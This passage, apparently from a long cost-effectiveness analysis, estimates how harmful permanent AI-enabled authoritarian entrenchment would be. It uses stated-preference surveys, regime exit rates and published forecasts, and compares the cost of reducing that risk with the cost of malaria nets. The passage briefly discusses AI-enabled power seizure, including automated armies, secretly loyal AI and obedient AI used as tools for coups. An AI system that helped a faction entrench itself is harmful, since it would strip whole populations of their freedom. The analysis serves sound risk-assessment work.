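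If people value safety this much, the welfare loss from entrenchment depends on how dangerous the democratic alternative would be. An authoritarian regime that ended a civil war might leave people better off by their own judgment, at least for a while.

Economic hardship may also make people more willing to trade away political freedom. *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?* (2025), an American conjoint experiment, found that support for the rule of law, political equality and free expression fell markedly in scenarios with economic disadvantage. Adserà and colleagues did not find that respondents' own income affected how much they valued elections. The results probably differ because the American scenarios described whether people could afford basic needs such as housing and health care, and someone worried about affording food may care less about courts than someone on a modest income.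 If automation put many people out of work before a regime took over, surveys from that period could show an unusually low price for freedom, and it would be wrong to treat that price as permanent.

Comparing freedom directly with health would avoid using income. AlphaGalileo's *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy* describes a 2025 survey in which Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked 896 Americans to make trade-offs such as physical ability against living in a country that upholds democratic norms. As an invented example, suppose people considered losing democracy as bad as losing the ability to climb stairs, and that this disability had a weight of 0.05. A year without democracy would then count as 0.05 DALYs, whatever the dollar value of a year of health. The answer would still depend on whether people were thinking of their own welfare or of what is good for the country.

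An earlier survey by some of the same researchers helps explain why stated prices exceed the losses in life satisfaction. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between combinations of aspects of wellbeing. Respondents gave high weight to happiness and life satisfaction, but also to family, health, security, values and freedom. They may want some of these things for reasons that their satisfaction scores don't reflect.

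### What people pay when the choice is real

Nobody in these surveys gave up a vote or received any money. Real choices are more convincing evidence, but the available ones involve other kinds of freedom.

*Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom* (Abrams and Rohlfs, 2011) estimates that a typical defendant in Philadelphia would pay roughly $1,000 for 90 days of freedom. The estimate comes from a randomised experiment in the early 1980s that changed how judges set bail. Defendants could pay bail or wait for trial in jail, and the paper compares how many paid at different amounts.

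That is surprisingly little compared with what people say they would give up for free elections. The eight-country study puts average American income at $6,000 a month, so an American who would give up 54% of it to keep free elections would pay about $9,800 over the same 90 days. It's hard to believe that people value elections ten times as much as staying out of jail. Defendants are usually poor, and many can't raise $1,000 however badly they want to go home, so the bail figure is too low for an average person. Prices have also risen since the 1980s. These explanations may not account for the whole gap, and some of it is probably there because giving up half of an imaginary income is painless.

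Laboratory experiments come closer to isolating the value of control itself. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz let people either make a decision that affected their earnings or hand it to a partner. Each person said how favourable the partner's decision would have to be before they would hand it over. The researchers then presented the two options as lotteries with the same odds and payoffs, but with nobody in control. On average, people valued the lottery that matched handing over about 17% more than the one that matched keeping control, which means they had been giving up that much money to decide for themselves.

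In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had people bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. The average participant sacrificed 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control, after adjusting for how well people thought they and their partners would do.

If people would give up 8% to 17% of their whole income to keep political freedom, losing it would be equivalent to losing 0.12 to 0.27 doublings of income, or 0.04 to 0.09 DALYs per person-year. Applying results from a quiz to political freedom is a big extrapolation. A participant in the laboratory decides alone and sees the result, while a voter shares the decision with millions of others, but a government also decides far more important things than who answers a quiz question. The experiments are most useful as evidence that people value control even when it brings them no money, which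 supports giving agency a value above zero.

Migration involves much larger stakes. Someone who accepts a 30% pay cut to move to a free country gives up 0.51 doublings of income. If they have no other reason to move, freedom must be worth at least 0.17 DALYs a year to them. Most migrants from autocracies gain income, so this calculation can't be done for them. Hong Kong is a better case because it was already rich when Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020. Well over 100,000 people have since moved to Britain on a visa created for Hong Kong residents, and some of them took worse jobs.

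Millions of others who could have applied stayed behind, but moving also meant leaving parents, friends and a language, so their staying doesn't prove they valued freedom less than the lost wages. Migrants' choices therefore give a minimum value of freedom for the people who care most about it, and the choices of people who stayed give a very loose maximum for everyone else. An entrenched regime might also close its borders, and the choices of people who moved from Hong Kong don't measure what they would have given up to avoid that.

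### Why the price is so low in China

People in China may care less about elections and prefer a government that delivers growth and order, just as the French care more than Americans about public health insurance. Adserà and colleagues find that country of residence accounts for 54% of the explained variation in how much people value elections, but less than a third of the explained variation in how much they value income and safety. Differences in wealth, age or education therefore can't explain most of the gap.

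The national difference may reflect taste, but the low price could also come from adaptive preferences or from never having seen a free election. The researchers say their study can't separate these causes.

Inexperience with democracy can't fully explain the differences in price. Indians have voted in national elections since the 1950s, yet urban Indians' price is only 46%. Hungarians wanted as much compensation as the British did for giving up fair elections, although V-Dem classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy when they answered. Egyptians also ranked free elections above most other things in the experiments by Chu and colleagues.

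People who have lost political freedom may understand its value better than people who never had it. Argentina, a military dictatorship until 1983, has by far the highest price in the eight-country study. Across the eight countries, each extra decade of age adds about 2.6 percentage points to the effect of elections on choices. Older people may care more about elections because they remember dictatorships, or people may simply value elections more as they age. Comparing Argentines who were adults before 1983 with those born later would be a better test, especially if researchers made the same comparison in a country with no recent dictatorship.

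People who think their fellow citizens aren't ready for democracy put less value on elections, and this holds within countries as well as between them. They may want freedom as much as anyone but expect elections to produce bad governments. If they are right, their low valuation is well informed. If they believe this because the government has told them so all their lives, their valuation reflects a factual mistake, and better information might change it.

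Fear could also lower the amount of income that Chinese respondents say they would give up for elections. A conjoint experiment partly hides their views, because someone who picks the society with elections can say they chose it for the income. But a cautious person might still avoid any society with elections. In the United States, social pressure probably raises the stated amount, so the true gap between the two countries may be smaller than the gap measured in the surveys.

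Researchers could test these explanations by running the same experiment with people who have recently moved from China to a democracy. If these people would give up more for political freedom with each year abroad, inexperience or adaptation would be the likely explanation. The researchers would need to follow the same people over time, because those who dislike democracy may go home.

### A price for permanent loss

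None of the conjoint experiments told people how long elections would be gone. A respondent who chose the richer society could imagine moving away later or protesting until elections came back. Both might be impossible under an entrenched regime, so the answers could understate the loss.

Survey answers could also overstate the value of political freedom if people overlook how well they would adapt to losing it. A respondent comparing two short descriptions is thinking about elections. After ten years without a vote, they would mostly think about work and family, as they do in daily life now.

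The respondents also couldn't consider losing the power to correct a disaster, because the descriptions fixed their income, safety and health care. Adserà and colleagues argue that their price therefore mostly reflects the value of elections in themselves, though they accept that some people may see elections as a way to protect those things over time. A permanent regime removes that protection. This is a reason to count the risk of abuse separately, but some respondents will already have included it in their price.

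Researchers could easily improve the experiments by varying how long the respondent would live and whether a society without elections will hold them again in five years, in twenty or never. If permanent loss of elections and dying five years earlier each lowered the chance of choosing a society by 20 percentage points (an invented figure), the two would be equally bad. The analyst could then express the loss of elections in years of life, without an income conversion or a neutral point.

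### Whose price to use

Using each country's own price respects what people say they want, but it values a Chinese person's loss of elections at less than a third of an American's. Many people would find that unacceptable, particularly if a dictatorship helped produce the low price. Using a single price for everyone avoids this but could be called paternalistic.

The simple average of the eight countries is 0.81 doublings, or 0.27 DALYs per person-year. Weighting the countries by population lowers the average to about 0.19 DALYs, because China and India dominate. This weighting also treats city dwellers in those two countries as typical of the whole population. Using the income curve raises the simple average to 0.35 DALYs.

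For someone who loses a working democracy, 0.25 DALYs per person-year is a reasonable middle figure. It may be too high because people were spending imaginary money, or too low because the person also loses free media, courts and protest. The range should be wide, from 0.05, about the value the laboratory experiments suggest, to 0.5, roughly the American price on the income curve. These figures assume that a DALY is worth three doublings. They would be 30% higher at GiveWell's lower rate of 2.3 doublings per DALY.

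Someone who already lives in an autocracy that becomes permanent loses only the free years they could have expected otherwise. If that is 8 years out of 40, the middle figure falls to 0.05. At the Chinese price it would be about 0.02.

The survey price can be added to the estimates for early death, illness and lost income, because respondents knew what income and safety they would have. Adding it to the life satisfaction estimate would count much of the same loss twice. The survey price also replaces the separate line for agency, since anyone who gives up income to keep a vote is already valuing a say.

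## Add up a lifetime's loss and compare it with preventing deaths

The yearly losses estimated so far add up to about 0.46 DALYs per person-year for someone who loses a working democracy to a surveillance autocracy. That total includes 0.036 for early death, illness and lost income, 0.1 for life satisfaction, 0.027 for surveillance, 0.25 for the price survey respondents put on political freedom, and an invented 0.05 for agency in itself. But it counts lost income three times and the wish to have a say in government at least twice. An analyst should use the result of one method as the main estimate and add only the losses it leaves out.

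### Three totals that avoid double counting

Someone who distrusts surveys altogether can stop at 0.036, which covers only deaths, illness and income.

The middle life satisfaction estimate already includes lost income but not early deaths. Adding 0.02 for health gives 0.12 DALYs per person-year, though this may count some illness twice. Anyone who thinks agency matters in itself can add a separate amount for it. Using the invented figure of 0.05 would bring the total to 0.17.

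The survey price mostly leaves out early death, illness and poverty, so adding all 0.036 gives 0.29. It already includes a value for agency.

| Main estimate | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, illness and income only | 0 | 0.036 | 0.10 |
| Life satisfaction, plus what it leaves out | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Survey price, plus deaths, illness and income | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.60 |

All the figures are DALYs per person-year. The high figures use the worst health estimate (0.04) and assume that the regime reverses democracy's whole 20% income gain over 25 years, a loss that averages 0.06 over four decades. The low figures assume no effect on health.

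The life satisfaction total is the best starting point because it comes from people who lived under these regimes, whereas survey respondents were spending hypothetical money. It equals 0.48 WELLBYs a year, which the worked example rounds to 0.5.

0.5 × 40 = 20 WELLBYs

The reference person would lose 160 WELLBYs by dying today, so a lifetime under the regime is one eighth as bad as dying. For the other figures in the table, the yearly loss gives the comparison directly. Death counts as one DALY for each year the reference person had left, so 0.29 DALYs in each of those years is 29% as bad as dying.

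### What permanence adds

Someone who loses a democracy to an ordinary autocracy may live to see the autocracy end. If the exit rate is h, the chance that the regime is still in power after t years is e^(−ht). Adding up these chances over the L years a person has left gives

expected years unfree = (1 − e^(−hL)) ÷ h

Someone with 40 years left can expect to spend 20 of them unfree at an exit rate of 4%, 30 at 1.5% and all 40 at zero. Compared with an ordinary autocracy that has a 1.5% exit rate, a permanent one therefore adds only 10 unfree years. Most of the harm to free people alive today comes from losing their democracy in the first place, rather than from the loss being permanent. A grant that stops the takeover saves the reference person 40 unfree years, while one that only keeps the new regime removable saves 10.

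For someone who already lives under an autocracy, those 10 years are the whole loss. Even a regime that isn't perfectly secure would cause most of that loss. At an exit rate of 0.25%, the reference person would spend 38 years unfree.

### How often autocracies become democracies

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. The median regime lasted 14 years, which implies that about 5% collapsed each year (0.693 ÷ 14). The exit rate from autocracy is far lower, because more than half of the collapses led to another autocracy, as in Iran, where clerics replaced the shah in 1979. The paper also reports that countries stayed autocratic without a break, whoever was in charge, for a median of 28 years by one definition of democracy and 23 by another. This implies an exit rate of 2.5% to 3% a year.

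Klimm (2022), in *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, found slower change over a longer period. He used yearly ratings of 193 countries from 1800 to 2018, on a 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy, to estimate the chance of moving from each score to every other in a single year. He then simulated 100,000 countries that started as full autocracies. They took a median of 69 years and an average of 84 to reach a democratic score, which implies an exit rate of about 1.2% a year. At that rate, the reference person could expect 8 free years out of 40, the same as the invented figure used earlier for people in autocracies.

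| Evidence | Exit rate | Years unfree out of 40 | Free years lost if the regime becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median autocratic stretch of 23 years | 3% | 23 | 17 |
| Median autocratic stretch of 28 years | 2.5% | 25 | 15 |
| Klimm's full autocracies | 1.2% | 32 | 8 |
| Monarchies since 1946 | 0.25% | 38 | 2 |

The figure for monarchies comes from very few cases. Geddes and colleagues find that about 2% of ruling monarchies fell each year, and democracy followed in only one of the eight countries where this happened. The figure is still worth including because the Gulf monarchies are the closest examples of a rich society whose people have no say in government.

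All of these rates are probably too high for lasting democracy, since some of the countries later slid back. They also weight countries equally, although about a quarter of the people in autocracies live in China, where the Communist Party has ruled since 1949. Recent data don't suggest a faster rate either. Nord and colleagues found only three countries that newly began to democratise in 2025, and 70% of autocracies that start the process complete it. Even if all three were among the world's 92 autocracies, that completion rate would imply an exit rate of only 2.3%.

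Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) studied more than 1,900 regimes in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* and found that full autocracies break down less often than regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features. Regimes in rich or fast-growing countries also last longer. An autocracy made rich by AI would have all these advantages, even without an automated army. If its rulers felt secure enough to refuse any negotiation, only force could remove them. Geddes and colleagues find that fewer than one in five autocracies that collapsed by force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders.

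A rate of 1.5% is a reasonable middle figure for the world without AI-enabled entrenchment. The 4% used above is higher than any of these records, so it is an optimistic upper limit. Hadshar argues that rulers would use an AI advantage to strengthen their hold on power, which would push the rate towards zero. If that will happen in existing autocracies whatever a funder does, a grant can't save the free years their people would otherwise have had.

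### Two billion free people and six billion others

Suppose that a permanent regime, or several of them, took over the whole world today. Each free person would lose 20 WELLBYs.

2 billion × 20 = 40 billion WELLBYs

About 2.2 billion people live in democracies, but some of them would have lost their freedom anyway. Klimm estimates that the median full democracy lasts 244 years before becoming an autocracy, so the reference person could expect about 38 free years, not 40. Rounding down to two billion people roughly allows for this.

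For the six billion people already under autocracy, an exit rate of 4% would have meant 20 free years each:

6 billion × 20 × 0.5 = 60 billion WELLBYs

At 1.5%, they lose 10 years each, or 30 billion WELLBYs in total. People who are already unfree therefore lose more than free people do at the optimistic exit rate and less at the middle one. Their loss shrinks as their prospects get worse because they have less chance of freedom to lose.

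Using the same 0.5 for both groups probably overstates the loss for people in autocracies. If the benefits of democracy build up year by year, as Loriente found for life satisfaction, the few free years these people could expect would bring less than the average benefit. At an exit rate of 1.5%, their loss would be about 30% smaller.

At the middle exit rate, the total loss is 70 billion WELLBYs, which is as bad for people alive today as about 440 million deaths. The free group accounts for 250 million of that 440 million.

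### Discounting, delay and adaptation

If the regime starts now, a free person's loss stays at one eighth of a death with discounting. Discounting matters slightly more for people in autocracies, because most of their free years would have come late. Their loss is about 25% of a free person's without discounting, 23% at a discount rate of 1.5% a year, and 20% at 3%.

The starting date matters much more. If the regime begins in 20 years, the reference person will have only 20 years left to live under it. The loss is then one sixteenth of the loss from a death today, or about one nineteenth with a 1.5% discount rate. A funder comparing future entrenchment with malaria deaths this year should therefore not use the full one eighth.

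If people adapted and the loss halved every decade, as in the earlier example, the total over 40 years would be about 7 WELLBYs instead of 20. Permanence would also matter less, because people would feel most of the harm in the first twenty years. But the middle figure for life satisfaction assumes that the gap grows with each year of lost democracy, so applying adaptation to it would be inconsistent. Adaptation should be modelled in a separate run that starts with an immediate loss.

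### If AI lengthens lives

Forty years may be far too short if advanced AI transforms medicine. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence launched. He assumes that they have 40 years left without it, and about 1,400 with it, if medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy twenty-year-old's. He also gives each year a quality weight, q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. Launching immediately raises people's expected quality-adjusted years if the risk of killing everyone is below

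1 − (q₀ ÷ q₁) × (40 ÷ 1,400)

With equal weights, the limit is 97%. An analyst could include entrenchment by lowering q₁. If the launch were certain to bring a regime that made each year one eighth worse, the limit would fall only to 96.7%, because the many extra years of life would far outweigh that loss. If AI adds only 20 years of life, the same change lowers the limit from 33% to 24%. Bostrom doesn't use the weight to account for political freedom, though he warns that a badly designed pause in AI development could increase the risk of coups and totalitarian control.

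For a free person, spending the rest of life unfree would still be one eighth as bad as dying today, even with 1,400 years to live, because death would take those years too. But permanence would matter far more to someone already under an ordinary autocracy. At an exit rate of 1.5%, they could expect to be free after about 64 years, with more than 1,300 years left to live. If the regime became permanent, they would lose about 95% as much as a free person who became permanently unfree, compared with 25% when both have 40 years left.

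Discounting removes much of this effect. Bostrom uses rates of 1.5% and 3%, and at 3% the figure falls from 95% to 33%. He also considers diminishing returns to extra years of life, and with a typical value from health economics, a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much.

The 40-year version is a better basis for a grant today, since nobody knows whether life-extending treatment will arrive in time. But a regime that kept such treatment for itself would do much more harm than one that only cancelled elections.

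### The four cases

The table gives the reference person's total loss in DALYs over 40 years. Dying today would cost 40.

| Case | Deaths, illness and income only | Life satisfaction as main estimate | Survey price as main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent tyranny | 11 | 13 | 18 |
| Surveillance autocracy | 1.4 | 4.8 | 11 |
| Rich society without a say | 0 | just under 2 | 10 |
| Existing autocracy made permanent | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

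The first row assumes four years of killing at the Khmer Rouge's rate, then 36 years in a surveillance autocracy for the survivors. It leaves out the survivors' terror and hunger during those four years, which could easily add 2 or 3 DALYs. The last row uses an exit rate of 1.5% in the two right-hand columns. Using the value urban Chinese respondents put on elections would lower that row's 2.9 to about 1.5.

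The measures disagree most about the rich society. Its people are healthy and report being nearly as satisfied as people in a democracy, but survey respondents say they would give up a lot of income to avoid living there. This case also depends heavily on how generous the rulers are. If handouts gave people half of what they would have had in a democracy, the income loss alone would be 13 DALYs.

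Nobody knows which regime would emerge, so an analyst has to average over them. Suppose that a free person who falls under an entrenched regime faces a 10% chance of violent tyranny, a 60% chance of surveillance autocracy and a 30% chance of the rich society. These are invented figures. Using life satisfaction as the main estimate, the expected loss is

0.1 × 13.2 + 0.6 × 4.8 + 0.3 × 1.8 = 4.7 DALYs

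This is close to the 5 DALYs implied by 0.5 WELLBYs a year. Violent tyranny contributes more than a quarter of the total, although it is the least likely of the three.

### Published probabilities

80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%, in a calculation it calls highly simplified. One input is a 5% chance that a dictator who could entrench himself, and tried to, would succeed. The economist Bryan Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.2% for the next forty.

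These estimates are a poor match for the harm to people alive today. The duration they require is too long, since forty years is enough to take the rest of the reference person's life. The 80,000 Hours estimate also covers too long a period, because many people alive today will die before the century is over. If the regime were equally likely to begin at any time in the next hundred years, the reference person's expected loss would be 8 years rather than 40. A 1% chance of worldwide entrenchment would then be as bad for the free group as 500,000 deaths, compared with 2.5 million if the regime began immediately.

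Newer forecasts cover a shorter period but a milder event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May–June 2026 survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. The experts considered the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies: the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada. The median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of them will be authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without that condition, the median expert expects little change.

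This is a forecast of backsliding, and most backsliding so far has been reversible. To get a probability of entrenchment, we would have to multiply it by the chance that these regimes then became impossible to remove. With an invented chance of 10%, the result would be 2.5%, which is higher than 80,000 Hours' figure. The number of people affected would range from about 130 million if the two countries were Britain and Italy to nearly 1.8 billion if they were India and the United States.

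In the same survey, the median expert gives a 5% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. That amounts to at least 40 million expected deaths. Worldwide entrenchment at the same date would need a probability of about 9% to be equally bad, in expectation, for people alive today.

### The cost of saving a life

If the risk is 1% and a grant removes a hundredth of it, the probability to use in the calculation is 1 in 10,000. Multiplying by the 1% again would count it twice.

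For the free group alone, lowering the risk of immediate worldwide entrenchment by one in a million is worth

40 billion × 0.000001 ÷ 160 = 250 deaths averted

The other main estimates give very different results. Counting only deaths, illness and income gives 72, while using the middle survey price gives about 570. The full range in the table of totals is zero to 1,200. Including people in autocracies raises the middle figure from 250 to about 440.

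GiveWell's best charities save a life for roughly $5,000, usually a young child's. GiveWell weights a young child's death as about one and a half times as bad as a death at forty, so the equivalent cost of preventing a death like the reference person's is closer to $3,200. To be as cost-effective as malaria nets, a grant has to achieve a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of entrenchment for about $800,000, or $1.4 million if it also protects people in autocracies.

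80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends $10 million to $100 million a year on work somewhat related to stable totalitarianism. If an extra $100 million a year for ten years lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, the cost for the free group would be $4,000 per death averted, slightly more than for malaria nets. If it lowered the risk by only a hundredth of a point, the cost would be $40,000.

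Later grants would probably achieve less than early ones, as funders run out of obvious things to pay for. The field may also be less neglected than it looks. 80,000 Hours notes that some of NATO's military spending, which totaled almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, also helps counter a totalitarian superpower. But armies do little to stop a coup at home, and an automated army could make one easier.

### What a government could justify spending

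Governments spend far more than $5,000 to save the life of one of their own citizens. Shulman and Thornley value a life at $7 million, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure. They estimate that a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They count only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, so the measures would save 181,500 American lives in expectation.

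Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate US agencies use. About 80% of that, $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive. The measures therefore pass an ordinary cost-benefit test even if we place no value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley think this matters politically, since voters wouldn't accept the extreme sacrifices that caring about future generations could seem to demand.

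Their total leaves out entrenchment, but the same method can price it. If a permanent regime is one eighth as bad as death for each of 330 million Americans, lowering its probability by 0.1 points is worth

330 million × 0.001 × ⅛ × $7 million = $289 billion

Applying the same discounting and counting only people already alive reduces this to about $117 billion. It would be nearly $270 billion if the survey price were the main estimate, and about $34 billion if only deaths, illness and income were counted.

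None of these would cover the whole $400 billion, but most of that money is for pandemics and nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. If that part of the programme also lowered the risk of entrenchment by 0.01 points, that reduction alone would be worth slightly more than $10 billion.

Some measures that reduce the risk of an AI disaster could make authoritarian entrenchment more likely. Making AI systems obey reliably, for example, could also help a would-be dictator, who needs soldiers that never refuse an order. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about strong international institutions, which might prevent catastrophes but which a totalitarian ruler could capture. By the estimates above, killing everyone would be about 18 times as bad for people alive today as entrenching a regime over everyone. On that basis, a measure that lowers the risk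 of extinction by one percentage point is worthwhile unless it raises the risk of worldwide entrenchment by more than about 18 points. Anyone who also counts future generations might weigh the two risks very differently.

### Which input changes the answer most

The table changes one input at a time. In the starting case, a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of entrenchment is equivalent to averting 440 deaths. This case assumes immediate worldwide entrenchment, a loss of 0.5 WELLBYs a year, an exit rate of 1.5% and a neutral point of 2.

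| Input | Range | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss | 0 to 0.6 DALYs | 0 to 2,100 |
| Neutral point | 0.56 to 5 | 320 to 1,750 |
| Where it happens | United States only, or everywhere | 43 to 440 |
| Exit rate without entrenchment | 0.25% to 4% | 290 to 625 |
| Start of the regime | in 20 years, or now | 260 to 440 |
| Discount rate | 3% to zero | 400 to 440 |

The yearly loss matters more than anything else in the table. The neutral point matters second most, but only when the loss is first measured in WELLBYs. Someone who uses the survey price converts income directly to DALYs and can ignore the neutral point.

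A grant's effect on the risk could easily vary a thousandfold, more than any input in the table does. Researchers have tested malaria nets in randomised trials, but they can't run one to find out whether a law against secretly loyal AI prevents a coup.

A funder can avoid some of these problems by working backwards from the price to the risk reduction a grant would need. Counting only the free group, a $10 million grant matches malaria nets if it lowers the risk of immediate worldwide entrenchment by about 12 in a million. The required reduction is 43 in a million if only deaths, illness and income count, and about 5 in a million with the survey price. The funder then has to judge whether the particular project could plausibly reduce the risk by that much.
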